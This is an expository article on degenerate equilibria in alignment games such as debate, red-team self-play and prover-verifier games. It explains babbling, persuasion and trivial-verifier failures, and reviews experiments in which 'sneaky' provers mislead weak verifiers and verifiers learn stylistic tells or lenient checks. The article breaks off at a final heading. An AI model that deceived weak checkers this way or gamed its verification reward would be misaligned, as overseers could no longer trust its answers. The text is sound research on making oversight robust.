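# Degenerate equilibria in game-theoretic alignment schemes and how to rule them out

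## What a degenerate equilibrium is, and the four kinds of game it affects

Some methods for training or checking AI systems make the systems play a game. For example, one model attacks another with hostile prompts, or two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The developers hope the game will bring out information they could not have gathered themselves. Such training can settle at an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. An equilibrium is degenerate if the overseer (the person or trusted system that wants an answer) learns no more from the game about what they wanted to know than they could have found without it. This can happen when a model refuses every request or a checker ignores the arguments it receives.

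### The four games

In a red-team game, an attacker writes a prompt meant to cause a failure, and a defender has to answer it well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to score each prompt and answer between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The paper's theory assumes that a bare refusal scores zero because it is safe but of little use. In the trained version, a single language model plays both roles, and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request.

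Debate has two players of equal standing and a judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic form. Both players see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Each player maximises its chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only one small point about passports, without comparing the destinations in full. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

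In a prover-verifier game, a strong, untrusted prover argues for an answer, and a weaker, trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth. In one of the paper's tasks, the verifier must decide whether a small image contains a blue plus sign but can process only part of the image, so the prover sends coordinates showing where to look. When there is no blue plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and a good verifier looks there and answers no. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) treats debate as part of the same family, with two provers and one verifier.

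Self-play on generated tasks needs no outside supply of questions. A proposer writes tasks and a solver answers them, often with one model in both roles. The solver earns reward for answers that pass some check, and the proposer usually earns it for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. In a related game, the model also writes the checks. *Sci-CoE* (2026) trains a solver to write solutions to scientific problems and a verifier to write strategies for checking them. The simplest reward for the verifier is the rate at which solutions pass its checks, but this is a bad reward for reasons explained later.

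### Equilibrium, completeness and soundness

A toy game can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Two offices exchange records, and each must choose either an old or a new file format. Each office gains 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently.

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If one office uses the old format, the other's best reply is to use it too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best reply, so no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Leaving aside random choices, this game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both offices use the new format and one in which both use the old. The second is stable even though both offices would prefer the first.

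If one office commits publicly before the other chooses, it picks the new format because it knows its partner will match its choice. This removes the bad outcome without changing the payoffs. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, replies optimally.

It can still return, though. Suppose the second office announces that it will use the old format no matter what. If the first office believes this, its best reply is also the old format. Neither office then gains by changing alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. But the threat is empty, because the second office would lose 2 by carrying it out if the first office chose the new format. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring best replies at every point the game could reach, including points that actual play never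 reaches. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) include the same requirement in their definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium, which requires the follower to reply almost optimally to every strategy the leader could have chosen, not just the one it chose.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. If one debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, the other's falls from 50% to 40%. The judge's gains and losses are not part of this sum.

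Real training usually adds a KL penalty, which the textbook games lack. It lowers a model's reward as its output distribution moves away from a reference model's, and is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between probability distributions. Liu and colleagues subtract from the reward a constant β times the summed logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token. Suppose the reference model refuses some request 10% of the time and training pushes this to 90%. Treating refusal as a single yes-or-no choice, the average log ratio is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.18, so training favors the shift only if refusing raises the reward by more than that. A zero-sum game is, strictly speaking, no longer zero-sum when each player has its own KL penalty.

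A verifier is complete if some prover can get every true claim accepted, and sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted. Suppose each claim has the form "this number is composite", and the verifier accepts only if the prover sends two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the number in question. For 8,633, the prover can send 89 and 97. This verifier is complete because every composite number has such a pair, and sound because no prime does. Neither property is enough on its own, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

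Learned verifiers make mistakes, so Hammond and Adam-Day use a version with error rates. The verifier must accept each true claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ and reject each false one with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$, whichever prover it faces, and $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s$ must be less than 1. A verifier that accepts every claim with the same probability $p$ has error rates of $1-p$ and $p$, which add up to 1, so the last condition excludes every verifier whose verdict has nothing to do with the claim. It still allows a verifier that ignores the prover and works out each answer alone with a 70% chance of being right, because its error rates add up to 0.6. Hammond and Adam-Day exclude this case separately by defining the game so that the verifier can't solve the problem without help.

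### A test for degeneracy

That gap suggests how to measure the thing directly. Take the overseer's accuracy after seeing the play, and subtract the best accuracy available to them without it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the play} - \text{best accuracy without it}$$

If the gain is zero at a stable point, the point is degenerate.

Irving and colleagues report numbers that fit this form. Their agents debated which digit an image showed, and a classifier that could see only a few of the pixels judged the debate. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, a gain of 29.5 points. With four pixels, it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%, a gain of 37 points. These gains show that the play was informative, whatever else was going on.

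In the second term of the subtraction, "without it" has to mean the best that this overseer can do with the time, access and ability they really have. A classifier that could see the whole image would do far better than 59.4% and would have little use for a debate. The first term can be misleadingly high. Anil and colleagues point out that a verifier can score well during training without checking anything, by picking up the prover's "tell", an accidental feature of the messages that correlates with the right answer. They therefore freeze the verifier and keep optimising the prover against it. If the verifier's accuracy then disappears, the two had not reached a stable point.

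The gain cannot be negative at an equilibrium where the overseer is a player rewarded for accuracy, because the overseer can always ignore the play. It can be negative when the overseer is a judge with fixed habits, as in debate. Two debaters may settle on whatever sways that judge, and the judge may end up worse informed than before. The definition covers this case too, since the overseer still learns no more from the play than they could have found alone.

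Debate and prover-verifier games come with a question to score. For red-team games we have to choose one, and a reasonable choice is whether the defender will respond well to a new request, harmful or harmless. In self-play, the question is whether the solver's answer is correct.

### Babbling, the oldest example

Economists worked out the basic case for communication between people. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a better-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when the message doesn't change any payoff by itself. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a version small enough to work by hand. A company, Rayco, is about to hire Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally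 likely. In each cell of the table, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Their interests agree. If Sally tells the truth and Rayco acts on it, Rayco expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 and Sally expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Neither has any reason to do otherwise, so honest talk is an equilibrium.

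In the other equilibrium, what Sally says has no connection with her ability. Rayco learns nothing and stays at even odds, at which the demanding job is worth 0.5 to it and the undemanding job 1.5. It therefore gives her the undemanding job whatever she says, so she loses nothing by babbling. Rayco now expects 1.5 and Sally 0.5. Both are worse off than under honest talk, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because Rayco would ignore Sally if she told the truth and would learn nothing from her if it listened. On the test above, Rayco identifies Sally's ability correctly half the time, as often as it would by guessing, so the gain is zero, compared with 50 points under honest talk.

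The argument uses almost nothing about the payoffs, so it shows that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. If the sender's message is independent of the facts, the receiver keeps their initial beliefs after every message, so the same action is always best. The sender gets that action whatever they send, so they are indifferent between all messages, including uninformative ones. The argument depends on messages not affecting payoffs directly and on every message being available whatever the facts are. Subgame perfection and its extension to games with private information don't rule out this equilibrium either, because ignoring an uninformative message is a best response for the receiver, not an empty threat.

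Farrell and Rabin think the babbling equilibrium of this particular game is absurd, because Sally and Rayco share a language, and people start from what words ordinarily mean and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to deceive. This seems right for people and should partly hold for language models, which start out with human language. It should hold much less for small networks that have to invent a code from scratch, like those Anil and colleagues trained.

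Shared language does not help once interests diverge. In Farrell and Rabin's second example, the demanding job pays better, so a low-ability Sally would get 2 from it instead of 0, and everything else stays the same. If Rayco believed her, a low-ability Sally would claim high ability and get 2 instead of 1. Both types would then make the same claim, so it would carry no information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, lists two situations in which every equilibrium is uninformative. In the first, sender and receiver play a zero-sum game. In the second, the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions. A prover rewarded for getting a "yes" from the verifier is in the second situation. If the prover's messages were cheap talk, the prover-verifier game would have only babbling equilibria.

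Between full agreement and full conflict, some information can get through. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender then reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that closer interests allow a more informative equilibrium. In the standard example, the truth is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias. With a bias of 0.1, the sender can convey at most whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both actions, and so has no reason to prefer either report. Once the bias reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium.

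Evidence breaks the pattern. If, in the second example, a high-ability Sally has a certificate that a low-ability Sally cannot obtain, the messages Sally can send depend on her ability. If Rayco offers the demanding job only to someone who shows the certificate, a high-ability Sally shows it and gets 2, a low-ability Sally can't and gets 1, and Rayco always places her correctly. Babbling also becomes harder to sustain. On seeing a certificate, Rayco would have to conclude that Sally's ability is high and give her the demanding job, so a high-ability Sally would show it. The silent outcome is still a plain Nash equilibrium, in which Rayco would ignore any certificate and Sally never shows one, but subgame perfection in its private-information form rules it out.

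The two factors of 8,633 are a certificate in this sense, and so are the coordinates of a blue plus if the verifier can look at the patch. Proofs make a prover-verifier game more than cheap talk only to the extent that the verifier can check them. They do not remove the plain Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, which Anil and colleagues identify in their own game. In their analysis, removing it requires changing the order of moves. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) contains a similar proof for a game with both an honest and a deceptive prover.

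Debate depends on evidence in the same way. Irving and colleagues let agents reveal a pixel or a passage from a document, provided that what they reveal cannot be false, and they note that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. Without evidence, a receiver can sometimes get honest reports by comparing two senders' stories. In an equilibrium Wolitzky describes, both senders report honestly because the receiver answers any disagreement with an action that both of them hate. No such action exists in a zero-sum debate, because any verdict that hurts one debater helps the other.

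### Three problems that look alike

When a game-based scheme yields nothing useful, the cause may be a bad equilibrium that the rules allow, a reward for the wrong behavior, or training that never reached an equilibrium. These causes can look the same from the outside.

Babbling in Sally's first game is a simple example of a bad equilibrium. The payoffs are fine and a good equilibrium exists, but the rules also permit a bad one. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Sometimes the rules permit only the bad outcome. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses an idealised leader-follower game, related to the prover-verifier game, in which a "sneaky" player supplies misleading evidence. Without that player, the equilibrium collapses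 to a trivial one in which all the cases are easy and positive.

The consensus reward in *Sci-CoE* fails in a different way, because the verifier earns reward whenever a solution passes its check. A check that looks only at the answer's format passes nearly everything, so it earns the verifier nearly the maximum reward. The solver then receives plenty of reward whether or not its science is right. This outcome is degenerate by the accuracy test, but it is also the best outcome the reward offers the players, so neither better coordination nor longer training would help.

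In the third case, the equilibrium itself may be sound, but the players are not playing it. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose when a fluctuation in play brings dishonesty back. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the little earlier work on learning in debate treats it as a repeated game with a fixed payoff table, in which play averaged over time converges to an equilibrium. This does not ensure that a deployed model plays the equilibrium, because developers deploy a current model, and current strategies can keep cycling even when their average converges.

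We can test for this third case by freezing all the players but one and continuing to train that one. If its reward rises, the system was not at an equilibrium. A flat reward is weaker evidence, because gradient training only explores nearby strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish local equilibria, where no player can gain from a small change in strategy, from global ones.

The problem is a bad equilibrium if the payoffs would keep players at the informative outcome once they were there, and a bad reward if they would not. In Sally's first game, the informative outcome would be stable. Under the consensus reward, the verifier would drift back towards the lenient check, because a strict check loses reward every time a solution fails it. Sally's second game falls between the two. Honest talk is unstable there, and Rayco could fix that either by changing what the jobs pay or by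 asking for a certificate.

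## Prover-verifier games where the verifier learns nothing from the prover

A prover-verifier game can leave the verifier no better informed than it was alone, and whether this happens depends largely on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues worked this out for a game with a single message. Each input $x$ has a correct label $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover sees $x$ and sends a message. The verifier reads the message, along with whatever part of the input it can process, and states a probability $v$ that the answer is yes. Each player tries to minimise a loss:

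$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log(\text{probability given to } y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log v\big]$$

The loss is 0 at a probability of 1, about 0.69 at ½, and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability falls to 0. The two losses are equal when the claim is true, but when it is false, lowering one raises the other.

### Eight orders of play

A strategy here is a complete rule of behavior, such as the weights of a trained network. The players can choose their strategies at the same time, or either can commit first. They can learn the problem instance (the input and its label) before, between or after these choices. That gives two simultaneous versions and six sequential ones. For each version, Anil and colleagues asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

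| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Instance, both players | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
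| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Half of the versions fail because the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the instance and its label. It picks whichever constant strategy, "always yes" or "always no", matches the label, and its loss is zero. Its verdict no longer depends on the message, so the prover's loss is the same for every message. Nonsense is therefore a best reply, and neither player can improve.

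A weak verifier can do this because the restricted view in the blue-plus task limits what a given network can do with an image, but not which network the verifier chooses. A network that outputs yes for every image needs no information from the image. An overseer who could choose networks this way would already know the answer, so the failure is mostly a warning about how to set up the game. The remedy is to fix the verifier's weights before the test instances arrive.

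The table's claim that good protocols are not equilibria in these four versions looks doubtful. A complete and sound verifier also has zero loss, and the prover cannot do better against it than an honest proof, so under the losses above, that verifier and an honest prover are in equilibrium too. Anil and colleagues show only that bad equilibria exist as well.

**Flood-the-zone.** Now suppose the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier commits second, and the instance comes last. Half of all claims are true. The prover can reveal everything, sending "1" for true claims and "0" for false ones, or it can pool, sending "2" for every claim. The verifier observes the prover's strategy and plays its best response.

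If the prover reveals everything, the verifier gives true claims a probability of 1 and false claims a probability of 0, and the prover's loss is

$$\tfrac12(-\log 1) + \tfrac12(-\log 0) = \infty.$$

If the prover pools, the verifier has to give every claim the same probability $q$. It minimises $-\tfrac12\log q - \tfrac12\log(1-q)$ by setting $q=\tfrac12$. The prover's loss is then $-\log\tfrac12 = \log 2$, or about 0.69, which Anil and colleagues write as 1 because they count in bits. The prover therefore pools, and the verifier does no better than chance.

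The prover also does worse by being partly honest. Under log loss, the verifier's best reply to any message is the probability that the claim is true given that message. These probabilities must average ½ because half the claims are true. Since $-\log$ is convex, spreading them out raises the prover's average loss. For example, if messages move the verifier to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 the other half, the prover's average loss is ½ × 0.105 + ½ × 2.303, or about 1.20, compared with 0.69 if the verifier stays at ½.

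This is a case of a general result from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which studies a sender who commits to a way of revealing information before a receiver acts. The sender does best by revealing nothing when its payoff is concave in the receiver's beliefs. The payoff is concave here because it is the negative of a convex loss.

Asking for a plain yes or no in place of a probability does not fix this, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example shows. A prosecutor wants a conviction, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation, the judge never convicts, and with a fully revealing one, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though the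 judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The judge now receives information, but it does not improve accuracy. Half of those convicted are innocent, so the judge is right in 40% + 30% = 70% of cases, the same as by acquitting everyone.

When the prover and verifier choose strategies simultaneously, before the instance is drawn, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is babbling, where the verifier learns nothing from the prover's messages. Suppose the verifier can mix three rules: "always yes", "always no", and one that outputs yes only when the message is "1". In one babbling equilibrium, the prover always sends "2" and the verifier puts equal weight on the two constant rules. The prover's loss is log 2 whatever it sends. The verifier's loss is also log 2, the lowest it can reach against a prover that always sends the same message. Neither player can lower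 its loss by changing strategy alone, so establishing a protocol requires both to change.

The bad equilibrium is fragile in an example this small. The verifier could move a tenth of its total weight from "always no" to the reading rule without changing its loss, since both rules answer no to a "2". It would then accept a "1" with probability 0.6, and the prover could cut its loss from 0.69 to 0.60 by revealing the truth. The babbling outcome is a Nash equilibrium only because the verifier gains nothing by moving first. A large network may have no loss-neutral change of this kind within easy reach.

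### Why the verifier should commit first

The two versions in which the verifier commits before anyone learns the instance pass both tests. The proof assumes that the verifier can choose a deterministic rule that is perfectly complete and sound.

A good protocol is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its strategy. The verifier already has zero loss. The prover gets every true claim accepted and cannot get a false one accepted.

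For the converse, suppose the verifier puts some weight on a flawed rule. If the rule is incomplete, it rejects some true claim no matter what the prover sends, so the verifier's loss is above zero. If the rule is unsound, some message gets a false claim accepted. The prover finds that message because it replies optimally, so the loss is again above zero. The perfect rule would bring the loss to zero, so the verifier would rather switch to it. This last step works when the verifier leads, because the prover adapts to the new rule. It fails in simultaneous play, where a verifier that switches still faces a prover sending nonsense.

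That reliance on the prover can fail if the prover has to commit before learning the instance. A sound deterministic verifier gives every false claim a probability of 0, which gives the prover an infinite loss. The prover's expected loss is then infinite whatever it does about the true claims, so sending nonsense is as much a best reply as sending an honest proof. One fix is to let the prover see the instance first. A prover with a true claim then has zero loss if it sends the proof and infinite loss if it doesn't, so it sends the proof. Another fix is to keep the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1. If they stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the prover's average loss is 2.31 if it reveals and 4.61 if it pools, so it strictly prefers to reveal.

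*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* avoids the tie by splitting the prover into two roles, a helpful one that should give correct solutions and a sneaky one that should give incorrect ones. A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more reward than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The helpful prover therefore always has a reason to be convincing, however badly the sneaky one is doing. The theorem assumes that the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. The paper acknowledges that real language models can implement only some of these mappings, and that training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

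That theorem's completeness condition also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, remove this requirement. They take a fixed solver, which may make mistakes, and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, while a sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that a set of strategies is a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator also argues for a wrong answer, so soundness requires the verifier to reject both translators' solutions.

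### When no perfect verifier exists

All these proofs need a verifier that can reach zero loss. Kim and Lee's example is a perfect classifier of solutions. But they count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a verifier that classifies every possible solution correctly must already be able to identify the right answer without the prover. It would still be complete and sound. The verifier-first theorem does not exclude this case, but Hammond and Adam-Day's requirement that the verifier need help does.

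The opposite case is a verifier too weak to follow the proof. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another and then accepts or rejects its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers collapsed, leaving the verdicts close to chance. The paper attributes this to the verifier's lack of subject knowledge. Committing to a rule first would not have helped, because the verifier had no good rule available.

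Verifiers that are useful but make mistakes fall between these cases. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who accepts a language model's claim only after it passes a series of checks. It assumes known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. These limits give a bound on the chance that the person ever accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses.

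One of their examples is Freivalds' check of a matrix product, which multiplies both sides by a random vector and accepts a wrong product at most half the time. Suppose the person carries out 98% of checks correctly. After five checks, a wrong product gets through at most about 3.5% of the time and a right one about 90% of the time. After ten checks, the figures are about 0.1% and 82%. Every extra check makes the review sounder but less complete, a trade-off that a perfect verifier doesn't face. The guarantee applies to a procedure that someone has already designed, so it doesn't show that a verifier would learn to follow one by playing a game.

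### What gradient descent reaches in the binary erasure channel

An equilibrium is only useful if training can find it. Anil and colleagues could determine whether it does for the binary erasure channel, a fuller version of the three-message example above. The prover sees a bit and is rewarded when the verifier answers 1. It cannot send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send one of several blanks, which the proof treats as a single message. So "1" certifies that the bit is 1, and the verifier only has to learn what the message means.

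Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and $b$ the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. If both bits are equally common, the verifier's best reply to a blank is

$$q_{\text{blank}} = \frac{1-a}{2-a-b}.$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ both start at ½, so the verifier gives a blank probability ½. A prover with a 1 does better by sending "1", which gets a probability near 1, while a prover with a 0 does better by sending a blank. If this pushes $a$ up to 0.9 and $b$ down to 0.1, the verifier gives a blank only 0.1, because most blanks now come from provers with a 0. A prover with a 1 then has even more reason to send "1". The process ends with $a=1$ and a verifier that accepts only "1".

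Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the desired equilibrium in the simultaneous game under some conditions. The prover must initially send every permitted message with nonzero probability. This excludes the babbling equilibrium as a starting point, since a verifier that never sees a "1" can't learn what it means. The proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and it smooths the verifier's probabilities slightly so that none reaches 0 or 1.

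If the prover leads, gradient descent from the same starting points moves in the opposite direction. At $a=b=\tfrac12$, with negligible smoothing, a small increase in $a$ changes the prover's loss at a rate of −0.69 if the verifier's reading of blanks stays fixed. A leading prover must also account for the verifier's adjustment, which raises its loss from sending blanks, and the rate becomes +0.31. The prover therefore sends "1" less and less often until it sends only blanks. Anil and colleagues show only local convergence for the verifier-first game, meaning that training settles on the good equilibrium if it starts close enough.

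They also trained small neural networks on this task, with 16 possible messages. A true verifier-first method has to work out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier, which takes a lot of computation, so they updated the two players in turn and looked for a Nash equilibrium. This shortcut is reasonable because every verifier-first equilibrium of the game is also a Nash equilibrium, but it no longer guarantees that the players avoid babbling. The verifier found the right protocol after roughly 400 iterations. They then froze its weights and tested it against a prover trained further to fool it and against messages optimised directly for that purpose. In both tests, it accepted every true claim and no false one.

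A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, and never with an adversarial one, accepted every false claim in the same tests.

The results for the blue-plus task were nearly as good, with a score of 0.99 out of 1 for resisting directly optimised messages, against 0 for the cooperatively trained verifier. They are weaker evidence because they come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The prover was also trained to solve the task before the game began, so its first messages already correlated with the labels and the verifier was less likely to ignore them. Anil and colleagues describe such measures as helpful but not essential. This one directly addresses the coordination problem, though, and designers can use it even when they can't make the verifier lead.

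### What a single message cannot prove

Hammond and Adam-Day show that the verifier-first theorem covers fewer problems than it seems to. The theorem requires a deterministic verifier that never accepts a false claim, which limits it to problems in NP, whose yes answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. For example, a factor certifies that a number is composite. Many other claims have no known short certificate, but a verifier can still test them by asking the prover questions and tolerating a small chance of error.

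In a standard example, a prover tries to convince a color-blind verifier that two balls differ in color. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colors differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. A single message from the prover couldn't convince the verifier, because the test depends on swaps that the prover can't predict. With enough rounds, such methods can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

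Simply allowing errors in the one-message game makes the theorem false. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a verifier-first equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system, one whose two error rates add up to less than 1. This is because the losses are averages over inputs, while validity has to hold for every input.

A verifier's equilibrium rule may not be valid, even when a valid rule is available. Suppose a verifier can choose between two rules, whatever the prover sends. The first is always right on common inputs and tosses a coin on a rare 1%, which includes both true and false claims. The second is wrong 10% of the time on every input. The verifier picks the first because its average log loss is about 0.007, compared with about 0.105 for the second. But the first rule is not valid, because its error rates on the rare inputs are ½ and ½, which add up to 1.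 The second rule is valid, with error rates adding up to 0.2, but it is not an equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day's own game, nip, makes two changes. The verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and the losses depend on the worst input instead of the average one. The verifier minimises its worst error on true claims plus its worst error on false claims. The prover minimises the first error minus the second. In the example above, the verifier's losses would be 1 and 0.2, so it would pick the valid rule. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies in this game is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium.

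That result depends heavily on what "approximate" means. Hammond and Adam-Day set the verifier's tolerance at 1 minus the lowest loss it could achieve, so a verifier counts as close enough to optimal whenever its error rates add up to less than 1. If the best possible total is 0.2, a verifier with a total of 0.99 still qualifies, though it is barely better than one that ignores the claim. Repeating the protocol can shrink such errors in classical proof systems, but it would not help a trained verifier that makes the same mistakes every time.

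The new losses are also harder to train on. A finite dataset may not contain the worst input, so Hammond and Adam-Day either assume that the problem is regular enough for average performance to carry over to the worst case, or add an adversary that searches for the worst inputs. Making the verifier lead is difficult too, because the exact update requires a calculation that is intractable for a large prover.

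### Games with more players

The same framework covers several other games, which differ in the problems they can handle in principle. The figures assume a polynomial-time verifier and provers with unlimited computing power.

| Game | Provers | Exchange | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | One message from a helpful or an unhelpful prover | MA (like NP, but the verifier can use randomness) |
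| Debate | 2, opposed | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2, cooperating | Many rounds of separate questioning | NEXP (like NP, but certificates can be exponentially long) |

In the Merlin-Arthur game, the verifier doesn't know which prover sent the message, but it can answer "not sure", which is a safe reply to a suspicious message. It would have no safe reply if it had to answer yes or no.

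Hammond and Adam-Day also define zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier should learn nothing beyond the answer itself. These add a second verifier that tries to extract extra information and a simulator that tries to reproduce the conversation without the prover's help. The prover earns reward when the simulator succeeds. This reward alone would encourage the prover to babble, since a prover that sends the same message at every turn is easy to simulate. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore rank the prover's goals, so that it first does as well as it can in the underlying proof game and only then limits the extra information it reveals. Without that ranking, the poorly chosen reward would cause the babbling, and letting the verifier commit first would not prevent it.

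In the mnip game, two provers share one loss and can agree on a plan beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions start, so the verifier can cross-examine them. Checking that neither prover could gain by changing its strategy alone would not be enough, because some lies work only if both provers tell them. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore treat the pair as a single player that chooses a joint plan, and require the verifier to withstand every such plan. With that change, the valid proof systems again match the approximate verifier-first equilibria. The verifier's extra power comes entirely from keeping the provers apart, since two provers who could talk during the questioning would be as hard to catch in a lie as one.

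## Trained provers and verifiers: what the experiments found

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, was the first large test of a prover-verifier game with language models. Models from the GPT-4 family played the game on grade-school maths problems with known answers. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers hoped that solutions a weak model can check would also be easier for people to check, which they called legibility.

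One model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. Each round starts by training a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The verifier trains on solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct. A new prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the frozen verifier. Only the solutions carry over to the next round.

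The verifier commits and the prover replies, as in the verifier-first game, but here the verifier learns from earlier provers without anticipating the next one.

### The reward that fitted the theorem worked worse

The theorem behind the game requires that a solution fitting the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that meets this requirement. A solution that fits the role earns the verifier's score, and any other earns −2, which is lower than practically every score.

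This setup trained badly. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round. The suspected reason is that the two provers quickly settled into different styles. A very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Because helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier could score well just by recognising the style, without learning anything about correctness. This is the accidental "tell" that Anil and colleagues warned about.

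The reward that worked better puts convincingness first. It takes the verifier's score for a solution and subtracts the average score of the whole batch of solutions sampled for the same problem and role. Calling the result $V'$, the prover earns

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

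Under this reward, the small classifier told the provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round. In the last round it did little better than guessing, and the verifier could no longer rely on style.

However, this reward can favor a wrong but fairly convincing solution over a right but unconvincing one. A helpful prover loses 0.2 for a wrong solution that scores 0.2 above average, but loses 1 for a right solution that scores below average. A solution that is both right and convincing still gets the highest reward, so this matters mainly on problems where the prover can't find one. The theorem does not cover this reward.

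### How hard the verifiers became to fool

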